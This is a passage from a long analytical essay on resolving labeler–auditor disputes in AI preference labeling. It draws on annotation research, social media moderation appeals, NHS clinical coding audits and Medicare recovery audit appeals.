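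If the designers have no preference, the vendor should keep the disagreement in the data. If six of ten careful labelers choose answer 1, training on all ten labels teaches the reward model to score it about 0.4 points higher than answer 2, since $\ln(6/4) \approx 0.4$. If the vendor keeps only the six majority labels, the Bradley-Terry formula fits this pair better the wider the gap between the scores. Other pairs and limits on training will limit the gap somewhat, but the model will still learn to be more certain than the labelers were.

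Kutlu and colleagues found a disagreement caused by a gap in the instructions. One worker rated an Australian dog-rescue site definitely relevant to a search about dog adoption. A reviewer lowered the rating to probably relevant, suspecting that the person searching was in the United States. The instructions hadn't mentioned location, so neither worker had made an error.

### Asking labelers to judge their own reasons

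Labelers can help adjudicators tell mistakes from real differences by reviewing their own work. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether one sentence made the other true, false or neither. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason.

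The annotators stood by 89% of their 1,933 reasons. Chance-corrected agreement on labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels whose annotators had rejected their own reasons, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted. Some of this increase is automatic, as it was for Nvidia's filtered labels. Even under the stricter peer test, the pairs averaged 1.28 acceptable labels each, so some differences remained.

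Annotators sometimes caught errors in their own labels that their peers missed. One annotator labeled two sentences as contradictory. In the first, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and in the second, they could cost as much as $5. The annotator's reason was that "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". The annotator later rejected that reason, presumably because a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the three other annotators accepted it, so a majority vote among those three would have upheld the mistake.

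A vendor could use this procedure by showing labelers their contested labels again after a delay, without saying whose they are. Their answers might be less honest, though, because a labeler whose rating is at stake has a reason to recognize the label and defend it, while these annotators lost nothing by admitting a mistake.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyzed the same judgments and found that acceptance depended much more on who was judging than on who had written the reason. It estimates that a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of typical reasons, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. The same variation among writers would change the rate only from 89% to 92%. Some judges also consistently found particular colleagues more convincing than other judges did. These estimates are rough because only four people took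 part, but they are still a good reason for a vendor to assign adjudicators at random and to have more than one decide close cases.

The reanalysis also found that annotators disagreed with the consensus more often on ambiguous items, but were less likely to reject their own reasons on those items. A labeler who defends an unpopular label may be stubborn, but may also have noticed a second reasonable reading.

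### Preferences, and language models in the discussion

It is harder to tell whether someone has changed their mind about a preference for a good reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were inconsistent enough on pairs where they had first called one answer slightly better that the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test models. A labeler who abandons a slight preference after reading an auditor's comment may therefore have done so without the comment. An experiment on arguing about preferences would need a comparison group that only looked again, like the one Schaekermann used. A vendor might also refuse appeals over slight preferences, provided it stops auditors from penalizing labelers for them.

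Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used a language model in preference labeling more cautiously than most. Their 599 annotators compared actions by AI agents, such as messages that might reveal private information. Each annotator chose a response, marked any leaks or omissions and wrote a reason before seeing an AI-written comparison of the information in each response. Annotators could then revise everything. The comparison can help them notice a missed detail without telling them which response is better.

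A model may influence labelers more when it explains its answers. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people labeling text alongside a language model sometimes moved toward its labels when they could read its explanations. They still wanted the explanations, and one participant said they helped in revising the labeling rules. Moving toward the model's labels is an improvement only when those labels are right. A labeler reading a fluent automated verdict is in much the same position as Drapeau's workers reading the researchers' polished arguments.

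Tamber and colleagues also used a model to check whether annotators' reasons were specific enough. If it often flagged an annotator, a person reviewed that annotator's work before the project removed them. This was a sensible precaution, because a good label can come with a vague reason, and removing an annotator also deleted all their work. Letting the annotator reply during this review would give the reviewer more information.

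The reasons were also useful for training. An AI judge scored responses more reliably when it was given people's preferences and explanations for other responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used those scores to train agents that better matched human views on privacy. The reasons a labeler and an auditor give in a dispute could serve the same purpose, even if the adjudicator never decides who was right. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

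## Appeals in content moderation

Social media companies use moderators to decide whether posts break their rules. Moderators challenge auditors who mark their decisions wrong, and users challenge moderators' decisions about posts and accounts. Moderators are in much the same position as preference labelers, since many are contractors whose jobs depend on how auditors judge their work. User appeals are a looser comparison because users are defending a post instead of a work record, but far more statistics exist on these appeals.

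### "Getting the point back" in Phoenix

For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts at an office in Phoenix. About 1,000 moderators worked there for $15 an hour. One of them, whom Newton calls Miguel, judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each.

Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them for audit. A Cognizant auditor, who earned $1 an hour more than Miguel, reviewed these decisions, and Facebook's own employees checked some of the auditor's verdicts. The two reviews produced an accuracy score, with a target of 95%. Moderators who fell below the target risked losing their jobs. The site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

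That is a small sample for a decision about someone's job. If an auditor checks 55 decisions, two marked errors leave the moderator at 96%, and a third brings the score just below the 95% target. A moderator who would score 97% if auditors checked every decision would still miss the target by chance nearly one week in four.

Moderators also had to choose both the correct action and the correct reason for it, so they could lose points for removing a post that deserved removal if they picked the wrong reason. Facebook announced rule changes almost daily on an internal news feed that showed posts out of order, and six employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top.

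A moderator who disagreed with a verdict could try to change the auditor's mind, which the staff called "getting the point back". They also called this an appeal, but it was a dispute, because the original auditor decided it. Newton points out that an error was, in the short term, whatever the auditor said it was, so moderators had good reason to contest every one. The site's accuracy was 92% when Newton was writing, and at that level a moderator would have four or five marked errors a week. If all 1,000 moderators had contested every error, the auditors would have received more than 4,000 disputes a week. With incentives like these, a large number of disputes is poor evidence that auditors are often wrong.

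Cognizant later required moderators to get a subject matter expert's approval before a dispute could go to the auditor. The experts were also contractors and earned the same extra dollar an hour. The requirement probably reduced the number of disputes, but a moderator with a good case now had to persuade two people. If each of them independently recognized seven good cases in ten, only about half of good cases would succeed. The expert might have been more useful deciding disputes than screening them, since the auditor still had the final say.

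Moderators who had lost too many points could take their cases to Facebook for a final decision. This was an appeal in the strict sense, but Cognizant sometimes fired moderators before Facebook had worked through the backlog and reached their cases. A labeling vendor could avoid this by waiting until a labeler's appeal is decided before dismissing them.

Facebook was also the only party that could say what its policy meant. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. The managers sometimes invented rules instead. When the policy didn't clearly cover images of erotic choking, a team leader decided to allow them unless the fingers pressed into the person's skin. An auditor who enforced that rule could mark a reasonable decision wrong, and a dispute inside Cognizant wouldn't reveal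 what Facebook wanted. Labeling vendors have clients too, and may be equally reluctant to bother them. In the Safe RLHF project, by contrast, labelers' questions reached the researchers.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that these stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Accounts from a dozen people can't establish how common the bad experiences were, but they are better evidence of the rules those people worked under.

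### Threats against auditors

Cognizant prohibited moderators from lobbying auditors in person, but two former auditors said it happened regularly. One of them, whom Newton calls Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting at his car after work. Five or six times in a year, someone tried to frighten him into changing a verdict, and he says they threatened to beat him. Randy started bringing a concealed gun to work and quit after about a year. Cognizant told Newton that it would investigate and would have stepped in if managers had known about the gun.

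Randy was an obvious target because the moderators knew who had graded them and he could restore the point himself. Threatening an auditor achieves less if someone else decides the case, and moderators can't easily threaten an adjudicator whose name they don't know.

Labelers can send abuse to auditors even if they work from home and can't confront them in person. In *User Appeals*, a guide to the appeals that platforms offer their users, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) warns that people can use open text boxes to send threats to employees. A labeling vendor could screen messages before auditors read them. Removing the text box would be a mistake, because labelers need somewhere to explain their judgments, for example that the code in answer 2 crashes on an empty list.

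Intimidating auditors can harm the data as well as the auditors. A frightened auditor may reverse correct verdicts or stop marking errors, which would raise accuracy scores even though the work had not improved.

### Disputes in Dublin and Tampa

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) describes similar conflicts at other sites, where Facebook generally set an accuracy goal of 98%. A moderator with 55 audited decisions could have at most one marked error and still meet that goal. Christopher Gray and Sean Burke moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for the contractor CPL Resources. Both say they were told they had lost their jobs because their accuracy had slipped to the mid-90s, which would have been close to the target in Phoenix.

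Gray deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot pressing on its chest, believing it showed a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead. They argued at length, the auditor refused to change the verdict, and the picture went back up. Both had seen the same picture, so the dispute was partly about how much proof the policy required. The people who wrote the policy could have answered that question, and their answer would have applied to every similar picture.

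Valera Zaicev, another Dublin moderator, began in Facebook's own building, where he reviewed 60 to 80 posts a day and could consult Facebook's experts on his region. CPL then moved him to a different building and raised his target to 350 posts a day. He lost access to the experts, auditors examined his work more intensively, and he argued with the auditors daily. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell which one caused the arguments, but his experience suggests that a vendor might prevent some disputes by giving people more time and someone knowledgeable to ask.

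Debrynna Garrett, a former moderator at Cognizant's Tampa site, told Barrett that disputes led to shouting and occasionally fistfights, which distracted everyone else. She was suing Facebook and Cognizant at the time. Clifford Jeudy, a former colleague, estimated that two-thirds of the errors marked against him were overturned. At that rate, a moderator's initial score of 92% would rise to just over 97%, which would pass in Phoenix but fall short of 98%.

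Jeudy concluded that the accuracy scores were never accurate. That may be right, but auditors might also have given in to end the arguments, and one person's recollection is weak evidence of how often disputes succeeded.

Facebook's vice president for these operations told Barrett that negative reports did not match what he had seen on visits to the sites. Cognizant announced in October 2019 that it would leave the content moderation business.

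### What is public about moderators' work today

More recent accounts are more about targets than disputes. For *The People Behind the Screens*, UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40. A moderator in Colombia complained that the quality standard changed every month and that workers who missed it lost their bonuses. Many interviewees said productivity bonuses made up as much as half their pay.

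At some companies, moderators who made an error had to watch the same disturbing material again until they gave the correct judgment. This causes distress, and it can also teach the wrong judgment, because a moderator whose auditor is wrong can finish the exercise only by agreeing with the mistake. Among other changes, the union wants companies to ensure that humans oversee performance evaluations.

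Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, updated in November 2024, describes regular audits of a sample of moderators' decisions, which the company uses to check consistency and find gaps in its policies. It also describes a tool for moderators to give feedback on the policies and software, but doesn't mention a way to dispute a score. Such feedback could lead to clearer rules even if it never changes a moderator's score, but a moderator who is about to lose a job needs more than a way to give feedback.

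Outsiders can't easily learn how often moderators now win disputes. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that direct research on the people who carry out moderation is rare, partly because companies impose strict non-disclosure agreements.

### How often users win

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a moderation decision through the platform's own complaint system. They can also go to an independent dispute settlement body, whose rulings aren't binding. In the first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

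*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025. The very large platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their original decisions, fully or partly, in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39%. The figures are self-reported, and most come from TikTok, Meta and Google. Data quality is still a problem. At a workshop on December 2, 2026, platforms and regulators discussed inconsistencies in how companies apply the reporting rules (European Commission, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

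Independent bodies report higher overturn rates. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers October 2025 to September 2026, when the centre received 43,000 cases. It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content. The rate in its previous report was 59%, although the two periods overlap by six months.

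Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In most cases, the centre couldn't review the content. It ruled for the user by default in 7,378 cases, mostly account suspensions, because the platform didn't supply the content. These default rulings aren't evidence that the platform's decisions were wrong. In the cases where the centre reviewed the content, it upheld 1,193 decisions and overturned 1,714.

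Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report the same problem at User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin. Some of them work there, and the others work for Tremau, which sells moderation software. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. But in cases where it needed to see restricted content, it had to decide 66% of them without the necessary information, and nearly all of these decisions went in the user's favor.

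The overturn rate can also depend on whether duplicate appeals are counted. According to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, the blogging platform Tumblr approved 3,255 user appeals in the first half of 2025, rejected 2,960 and classed 1,441 as duplicates. The table gives two defensible overturn rates for each organization.

| Organization | Cases counted | Share decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, to March 2026 | Only those where it saw the content | 59% |
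| Appeals Centre Europe, to March 2026 | All decisions, including defaults | 88% |
| User Rights | Only those with a substantive legal review | 72% |
| User Rights | All concluded proceedings | 84% |
| Tumblr | All appeals except duplicates | 52% |
| Tumblr | All appeals received | 43% |

A labeling vendor could also rule for the labeler by default, restoring their pay and rating, when an auditor doesn't defend a verdict in time. But nobody would have reviewed the label again, so the vendor should have someone else check it before adding it to the training data.

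Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the platform will act on the decision. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled almost 90% of cases as User Rights recommended, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. A vendor that lets adjudicators rule on labels would also need to check that restored labels reach the dataset.

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Frequently asked questions*, its reviewers' pay doesn't depend on how they decide cases. An adjudicator paid by a labeling vendor should have the same protection, especially if upholding a verdict saves the vendor money.

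### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

TSPA's guide *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* warns that appealed cases often differ from the rest. People usually appeal because they sincerely think the decision was a mistake and care enough to contest it. Someone who posts obvious spam is less likely to bother. So if platforms reverse 30% of the decisions that users appeal, the share of all decisions that moderators get wrong may be different.

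Let $e$ be the share of all verdicts that are wrong, $w$ the share of wrong verdicts that people contest, and $c$ the share of correct verdicts that people contest. If adjudicators never make mistakes, then

$$\text{overturn rate} = \frac{e\,w}{e\,w + (1-e)\,c}$$

The overturn rate therefore depends on who appeals as well as on how many verdicts are wrong. The table compares two imaginary labeling vendors, each with 1,000 audit verdicts. Labelers at both vendors contest 40% of the wrong verdicts. Those at the first rarely contest a correct verdict, but those at the second, where every point affects their pay, contest a fifth of the correct ones.

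| | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts contested | 20 | 80 |
| Correct verdicts contested | 10 | 160 |
| Overturn rate | 67% | 33% |
| Overturned verdicts as a share of all verdicts | 2% | 8% |

The second vendor's auditors make four times as many mistakes, but its overturn rate is half as high. The bottom row is more useful because it gives a minimum for the true error rate if the adjudicators are right, but it misses most of the errors at both vendors because labelers contested fewer than half of them.

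How hard it is to appeal also affects which appeals are filed. TSPA notes that a one-click form attracts many appeals with little chance of success, while a longer form discourages people who doubt that anyone will listen. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has four months from November 30 to make it simpler to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Even if its moderators' accuracy doesn't change, Meta's overturn rate might fall if this brings in more weak appeals, or rise if people with good cases had been giving up.

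Overturn rates also depend on what is being appealed. In its earlier report, Appeals Centre Europe reported overturning 35% of the account suspensions it could review, 52% of the decisions to remove content and 63% of the decisions to leave reported content up. It overturned 36 of 45 decisions (80%) to leave up reported scams. Between April and September 2026, fraud and scams became the policy area with the most eligible cases. This may account for part of the rise from 59% to 74%, so the increase isn't good evidence that moderation got worse.

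Some reversals happen because the rules changed. TSPA says platforms can judge an appeal under the current policy, so that reviewers don't have to remember old versions. A reversed decision may therefore have been correct when the moderator made it. For preference labels, a vendor could use both versions of the guidelines. The version in force when the work was done should determine the labeler's rating, and the current version should determine whether the label stays in the dataset.

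Reviewers' mistakes distort the rate too. If they see only what the original moderator saw, they are likely to repeat an error caused by missing context. Letting the user explain can supply that context, but the explanation may be false or misleading.

TSPA describes large random samples as the simplest way to get statistically rigorous data on the quality of decisions, though they take a lot of reviewers' time. The samples have to include verdicts that nobody contested.

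### Finding out why verdicts are wrong

Auditors in Phoenix checked no more than 4% of Miguel's decisions, so even a perfect dispute process could directly correct very few of them. An appeal can be more useful if it leads someone to the cause of the mistake. TSPA recommends root-cause analysis, which means defining a problem, gathering data, listing possible causes, confirming one, fixing it, and checking that the fix worked.

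Suppose adjudicators at a labeling vendor usually overturn five verdicts a week on coding tasks, but one week they overturn 30. Most of the 30 concern labels that favored working code with few comments. An analyst sorts the cases by date, auditor and office and finds that 26 came from one office, all after the guidelines changed on Tuesday. The auditors there might be new, the revised wording might be confusing, or the office might never have received it. TSPA gives a missed training update at a single office as an example of a common cause.

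The analyst asks the auditors and learns that they are using the old version. Auditors at the other offices have the new version and aren't making the mistake, which supports the explanation. The vendor sends out the correct guidelines, but it also has to recheck the office's other coding verdicts since Tuesday. There might be 400 of these, and the labelers who lost points without complaining deserve the same correction as those who appealed. Some labelers may already have started choosing the commented code to please the auditors, so their recent labels need checking too. A new sample the following week would show whether the problem had stopped.

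The analyst could do this only because the adjudicators had recorded why they overturned each verdict, not just that they had. Eder and colleagues similarly argue that if the DSA's settlement bodies give specific reasons for their rulings, platforms can use them to find inconsistent policies and improve moderators' training.

Vendors can also collect this information without hearing appeals. TSPA describes "disagreement reports", which let users say a decision was wrong without any promise that it will be reviewed. A labeler could flag a verdict in a few seconds instead of spending 20 unpaid minutes on a written case. If 50 labelers flagged verdicts under the same guideline, the vendor would know to check that guideline. Flags alone wouldn't restore anyone's pay, though, and labelers would probably stop using them if nothing ever changed.

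### What a written policy can settle

Moderators apply a written policy, which makes their decisions easier to review than many preference labels. Appeals Centre Europe assesses whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account, rather than whether its reviewers would like to see the post on Facebook. An adjudicator of preference labels can make a similar assessment only where the guidelines cover the disputed judgment, and they may not explain what makes one poem better than another.

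Moderators often disagree even when they share a policy. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit judged comments from their own communities. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of the comments in one study and 23% in the other. The moderators' judgments also differed more than a quarter of the time from what had happened to the comments. Disagreement is probably even more common over preferences, judging by the students who relabeled Anthropic's data.

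Koshy and colleagues built a system that predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and recommends sending them to a panel. Panel members can't see each other's votes before casting their own. In a simulation using a large set of ratings of toxic comments, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. In a smaller test, where paid workers applied a real Reddit rule, 60% of the cases had to go to panels to get a similar result.

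A labeling vendor could use such a system to get a second opinion on doubtful verdicts before they affect a labeler's rating, which might prevent some appeals. Although the system improves consistency, a panel can still consistently reject a reasonable minority preference.

Moderation also has an outside check that labeling lacks. Miguel complained that accuracy meant only agreement, so if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, Cognizant counted the decision as correct. In the EU, a user who reported the post could challenge the decision to leave it up. No outsider can do the same when a labeler and an auditor both prefer the wrong answer to a question about time zones. The labeler has no reason to object, and the chatbot's future users will never see the comparison. Another labeler who judged the same pair might catch the mistake if the vendor let labelers question verdicts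 on other people's work.

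## Disputes in clinical coding audits

Clinical coders and their auditors can settle many disagreements by looking up the answer. When a patient leaves an NHS hospital in England, a coder reads the notes and codes the diagnoses using ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and the procedures using OPCS-4, a British classification. The codes place each stay in a payment group, which helps determine what the hospital earns.

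Coders' jobs can depend on their audit results. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust's *Clinical Coding Policy* (2023) expects a full-time coder to handle 7,000 to 7,500 episodes a year with 90% accuracy at audit. (An episode is the part of a hospital stay spent under one consultant.) The trust helps coders improve if they miss the target, but questions whether they can do the job if they keep missing it.

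### How an audit works

NHS England's *Data Security Standard 1* (2023) requires general hospital trusts to audit at least 200 episodes a year, or 2% of the total if that is fewer. Mental health trusts must audit at least 50. The auditor must be approved but may work for the trust.

Digital Health and Care Wales' *Clinical Coding Audit Methodology* explains how auditors in Wales apply NHS England's methodology. They start with a random list of episodes, none longer than ten days, from a national database. Hospital staff find the case notes and attach a copy of the original codes. If the notes don't contain the right episode, the auditors mark it "unsafe to audit" and replace it with another.

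The auditors check each code against the notes and the national coding standards. They look for codes that are wrong, missing, irrelevant or in the wrong order, and count main and secondary codes separately. At least 90% of main diagnoses and procedures should be correct, and at least 80% of secondary ones. Because the original codes are attached to the notes, an auditor can see the coder's answer before forming an opinion, which may make agreement more likely.

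The auditors also record what caused each error. Coding software may have rearranged the codes, or the coder may have followed a hospital policy that violates national standards. NHS England counts these errors against the trust's accuracy score because the data is still wrong, but auditors must list them separately from coders' own mistakes in the report. The same distinction would suit preference labeling. If a labeler follows a faulty instruction, the vendor can remove the label without lowering the labeler's rating.

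Welsh auditors leave extra codes out of the error rate because deciding whether a minor condition is relevant takes discretion. They still report these cases and use examples of them for training. A labeling vendor could treat disagreements over slight preferences the same way.

### When a coder can object

English audits leave time for an objection before the results are final. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals offers audits that include a written report and a meeting after the auditor has checked the records. UK Standards' *Prepare, conduct and report the results of a clinical coding audit*, a 2010 description of the auditor's job, lists an interview after the audit and then the final report.

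Hospitals seem to have a better opportunity to object than individual coders. Manoy (2013) audited Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust for the Audit Commission, then England's public spending watchdog. The trust received the report for review in March, and the final version came out in May. Under a job description from Leeds Teaching Hospitals, the trust's own auditor signs off errors found by outside auditors and challenges their decisions "when appropriate".

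A coder in Leeds therefore has an expert who can argue with the outside auditor. But the same expert also audits the coders and represents the hospital. The hospital has less reason to contest an error that embarrasses one coder but makes little difference to its results.

Hospital policies give individual coders less protection:

- Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Clinical Coding Policy and Process* (2022) has an auditor check 25 sets of case notes per coder each year. Coders sign a form acknowledging any changes to their coding practice.
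- Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *Clinical Coding Policy and Procedure* (2025) provides for monthly accuracy audits, after which the coder completes an error report.
- At Royal Wolverhampton, the coding team checks recent data together and discusses errors in a meeting before correcting the record.

None of these policies includes a procedure for coders to contest an auditor's finding or specifies who would decide. Coders may well object in meetings, and a sensible auditor would listen, but the policies don't guarantee them an answer.

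As in Phoenix, the sample is small enough for one wrong finding to matter. If 25 sets of notes contained one main diagnosis each, a coder with two errors would score 92%, and a third error would reduce the score to 88%. Worcestershire expects each full-time coder to handle 7,500 episodes a year, so its individual audits cover about one episode in 300.

Coders have a clearer route for asking what a rule means. In Worcestershire, they first consult the manuals, then ask colleagues in a group chat, and then go to a team leader. If nobody can answer, the coding manager sends the question to the national service and later emails the reply to everyone. NHS Digital's *Terminology and Classifications* describes this service as the definitive source of coding standards in England, offering expert advice and a database of queries.

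This lets a coder question a rule without accusing the auditor of a mistake, and the answer also helps people who didn't ask. However, the coder relies on a manager to pass the question on, and that arrangement failed at Cognizant in Phoenix.

Coders and doctors can't settle disagreements by making up their own rules. At Royal Wolverhampton, only the head of coding and a clinical director can make a local agreement, which may fill a gap in the national standards but can't contradict them. Any later national guidance on the subject replaces the local agreement for future cases.

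NHS England's guidance also limits auditors. They don't pursue anything they can't check against the official classifications and reference books, and they judge codes by the standards in force when the coder did the work. If labeling vendors adopted both rules, an auditor could fault a labeler for choosing working computer code over readable code only if the guidelines in force when the labeler did the work put readability first.

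American hospitals and audit firms often include an explicit step, called a rebuttal, in which the coder responds to the draft findings. The coder usually has a few days to reply, citing the official coding guidelines or *Coding Clinic*, the American Hospital Association's publication of coding advice. The auditor then withdraws the finding or explains why it stands. If the coder and auditor still disagree, a manager or second auditor may decide, and they can send an unclear question to the association. The rebuttal is a dispute, and the review by a manager or second auditor is an appeal. The details vary because hospitals and firms write their own procedures for internal audits.

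### What English audits found

The Audit Commission began checking the codes behind hospital payments across England in 2007/08. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reported in *Audit finds no proof of coding gaming* that auditors examined about 50,000 episodes worth more than £72 million. On average, 9.4% were in the wrong payment group, with error rates ranging from 0.3% to 52%.

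Later audits measured slightly different things, so their results don't form a single trend.

| Audit | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2007/08 | Wrong payment group | 9.4% |
| 2007 to about 2010 | Wrong code | Fell from 16% to 11% |
| 2013/14 | Payment for a hospital stay changed | 7.0% |

The middle row comes from HFMA's *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain*, and the last comes from *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS*, a report by the healthcare data company CHKS. The 2013/14 rate is probably higher than the national rate, because auditors chose 40 of the 50 trusts for their past errors.

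The fall from 16% to 11% is encouraging. The Audit Commission sampled records at random from four specialties at every trust, so the improvement can't have come from auditing better hospitals later. But without a group of trusts that nobody audited, it is hard to tell how much the audits contributed. Hospitals also had a financial reason to improve their coding.

These figures treat the auditors' codes as correct, so they can't show how often a coder would have won an argument.

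The Audit Commission found no real evidence in 2007/08 that hospitals were systematically exaggerating their work to get paid more. The errors it found were worth about £3.5 million, or 5% of the payments examined, but overpayments and underpayments nearly cancelled out. In 2013/14, overpayments and underpayments added up to 4.1% of the value of payments, but the difference between them was only 0.1%.

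Comparing gross and net errors would be a useful check on preference data too. Suppose adjudicators overturn 100 auditor verdicts on pairs in which one answer is much longer. If 52 of those verdicts favored the longer answer and 48 the shorter, there is little sign of a shared bias toward length. If 90 favored the longer answer, the auditors may be following a mistaken rule. Even random preference errors weaken what the reward model learns, whereas payment errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

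### Letting a doctor and a coder work it out

*Financial and clinical governance implications of clinical coding accuracy in neurosurgery* describes an audit that combined doctors' knowledge of what happened to patients with coders' knowledge of which codes the rules allow. Neurosurgeons trained in coding checked 386 patient episodes and discussed any suspected errors with an experienced coder. The researchers then compared the original codes with the ones agreed in these discussions.

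The audit found at least one wrong code in 71 episodes (18.4%). There were 36 errors in diagnosis codes and 93 in procedure codes. The high share of procedure errors suggests that surgeons are particularly useful for checking how coders describe operations, though the result may not apply to other specialties.

The 18.4% includes only errors that remained after discussion, so it doesn't show how often the coder persuaded the surgeon that the original code was right, which would be the most useful figure for judging a right of reply. The audit could also have missed errors, because the neurosurgeons and the coder discussed only the codes that the neurosurgeons suspected were wrong. They agreed on the final codes together, and nobody independently checked whether discussion had made the codes more accurate.

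A similar arrangement could work for specialist preference labels. If a doctor and an auditor disagree about two medical answers, the doctor can say which treatment is safe, and the auditor can say how to weigh safety against detail under the guidelines. Neither should automatically decide both questions.

### Does feedback from an audit improve the work?

The best evidence on audit and feedback comes from studies of healthcare workers in general, not coders. Ivers and colleagues' 2025 update of the Cochrane review *Audit and feedback* covers 292 randomized trials. In a typical trial, researchers measure how often doctors or nurses follow recommended practice and report the results to them. Feedback raised that rate by about six percentage points on average, although the median was only about three.

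In the review, feedback seemed to work better when people could interact with whoever delivered it and got help making a plan to improve. This modestly supports two-way feedback, but the comparison is mostly between trials that also differed in other ways. The review doesn't isolate the effect of letting people contest the findings, and a doctor who can discuss the results may still have no way to get a mistaken one changed.

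Labelers might respond more strongly than doctors, to mistaken feedback as well as to correct feedback, because their pay can depend on the results.

### Hospitals against Medicare's auditors

Appeals overwhelmed an audit system in Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare hires private companies, called recovery auditors, to look for mistakes in payments it has already made. These companies keep a share of the money they recover, originally between 9% and 12.5%.

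A hospital can appeal an adverse finding through five levels. The first appeal goes to a company that processes Medicare claims, and the second goes to a separate, independent contractor. The hospital can then appeal to an administrative law judge, a review council and finally a federal court.

Few healthcare providers appealed at first. In 2013, the US health department's inspector general reported that providers had appealed about 6% of the overpayments that recovery auditors identified in fiscal years 2010 and 2011, and won 44% of those appeals. If the winning appeals were all justified, at least 2.6% of the findings were wrong, but the figures don't show how many of the uncontested 94% were also wrong.

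Hospitals later reported appealing far more often. In the American Hospital Association's surveys from around 2013, members said they appealed roughly half of the auditors' denials and won about two-thirds of the completed appeals. The surveys were voluntary, and hospitals with the most denials had the most reason to respond.

The outcome also depended on who heard the case. In 2012, the inspector general reported that administrative law judges had ruled fully in favor of appellants in 56% of cases in fiscal year 2010, and in 72% of hospital cases. Individual judges' rates ranged from 18% to 85%. These figures cover Medicare appeals generally, not just recovery audits. The judges may have received different mixes of cases, but such a wide range suggests a hospital's chances depended partly on luck. The report also found that judges tended to interpret Medicare's policies less strictly than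 the contractors at the previous level of appeal.

According to the US Government Accountability Office, appeals reaching the judges rose from about 42,000 in fiscal year 2010 to about 433,000 in 2014, and recovery audits of hospital stays were a major cause. The law gives judges 90 days to decide a case, but by 2018 the average wait was more than three years. That year, in a lawsuit by the American Hospital Association, a federal court ordered the health department to clear about 427,000 pending appeals by the end of fiscal year 2022. The department cleared nearly all of them.

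Many of the hospital cases were about whether a patient had needed to be admitted. Suppose someone with chest pain stays in hospital for one night, and the tests find nothing serious. The hospital bills Medicare for an inpatient stay. The auditor argues that the doctor should have kept the patient under observation as an outpatient, which usually costs Medicare less. The hospital and the auditor have the same notes and rules, but they disagree about how worried a reasonable doctor would have been.

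Medicare made the rule more definite in October 2013. An inpatient stay is now generally appropriate if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care that crosses two midnights. This made many cases easier to decide, though the doctor still has to use judgment to predict how long the patient will stay. A clearer rule can still be a poor one, since some patients who leave after one night may have been sicker than others who stay for two.

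In 2014, Medicare also announced new terms for recovery auditors. Auditors had to give providers 30 days to discuss a finding before sending it for payment adjustment. They had to wait for their fee until the second level of appeal was over, and keep the share of their findings overturned at the first level below 10%. Auditors didn't decide those appeals, but they could keep their overturn rate low by avoiding doubtful cases, including some where Medicare had overpaid.

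Medicare dealt with part of the backlog by settling. In 2014, it offered hospitals 68% of the disputed payment for many short inpatient stays if they dropped their appeals. Hospitals accepted the offer for about 300,000 claims and got most of their money much sooner, but nobody decided which of those claims had been correct. Settling disputes this way would leave a labeling vendor with unchecked labels, just as ruling for labelers by default would.

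### What a rulebook can settle

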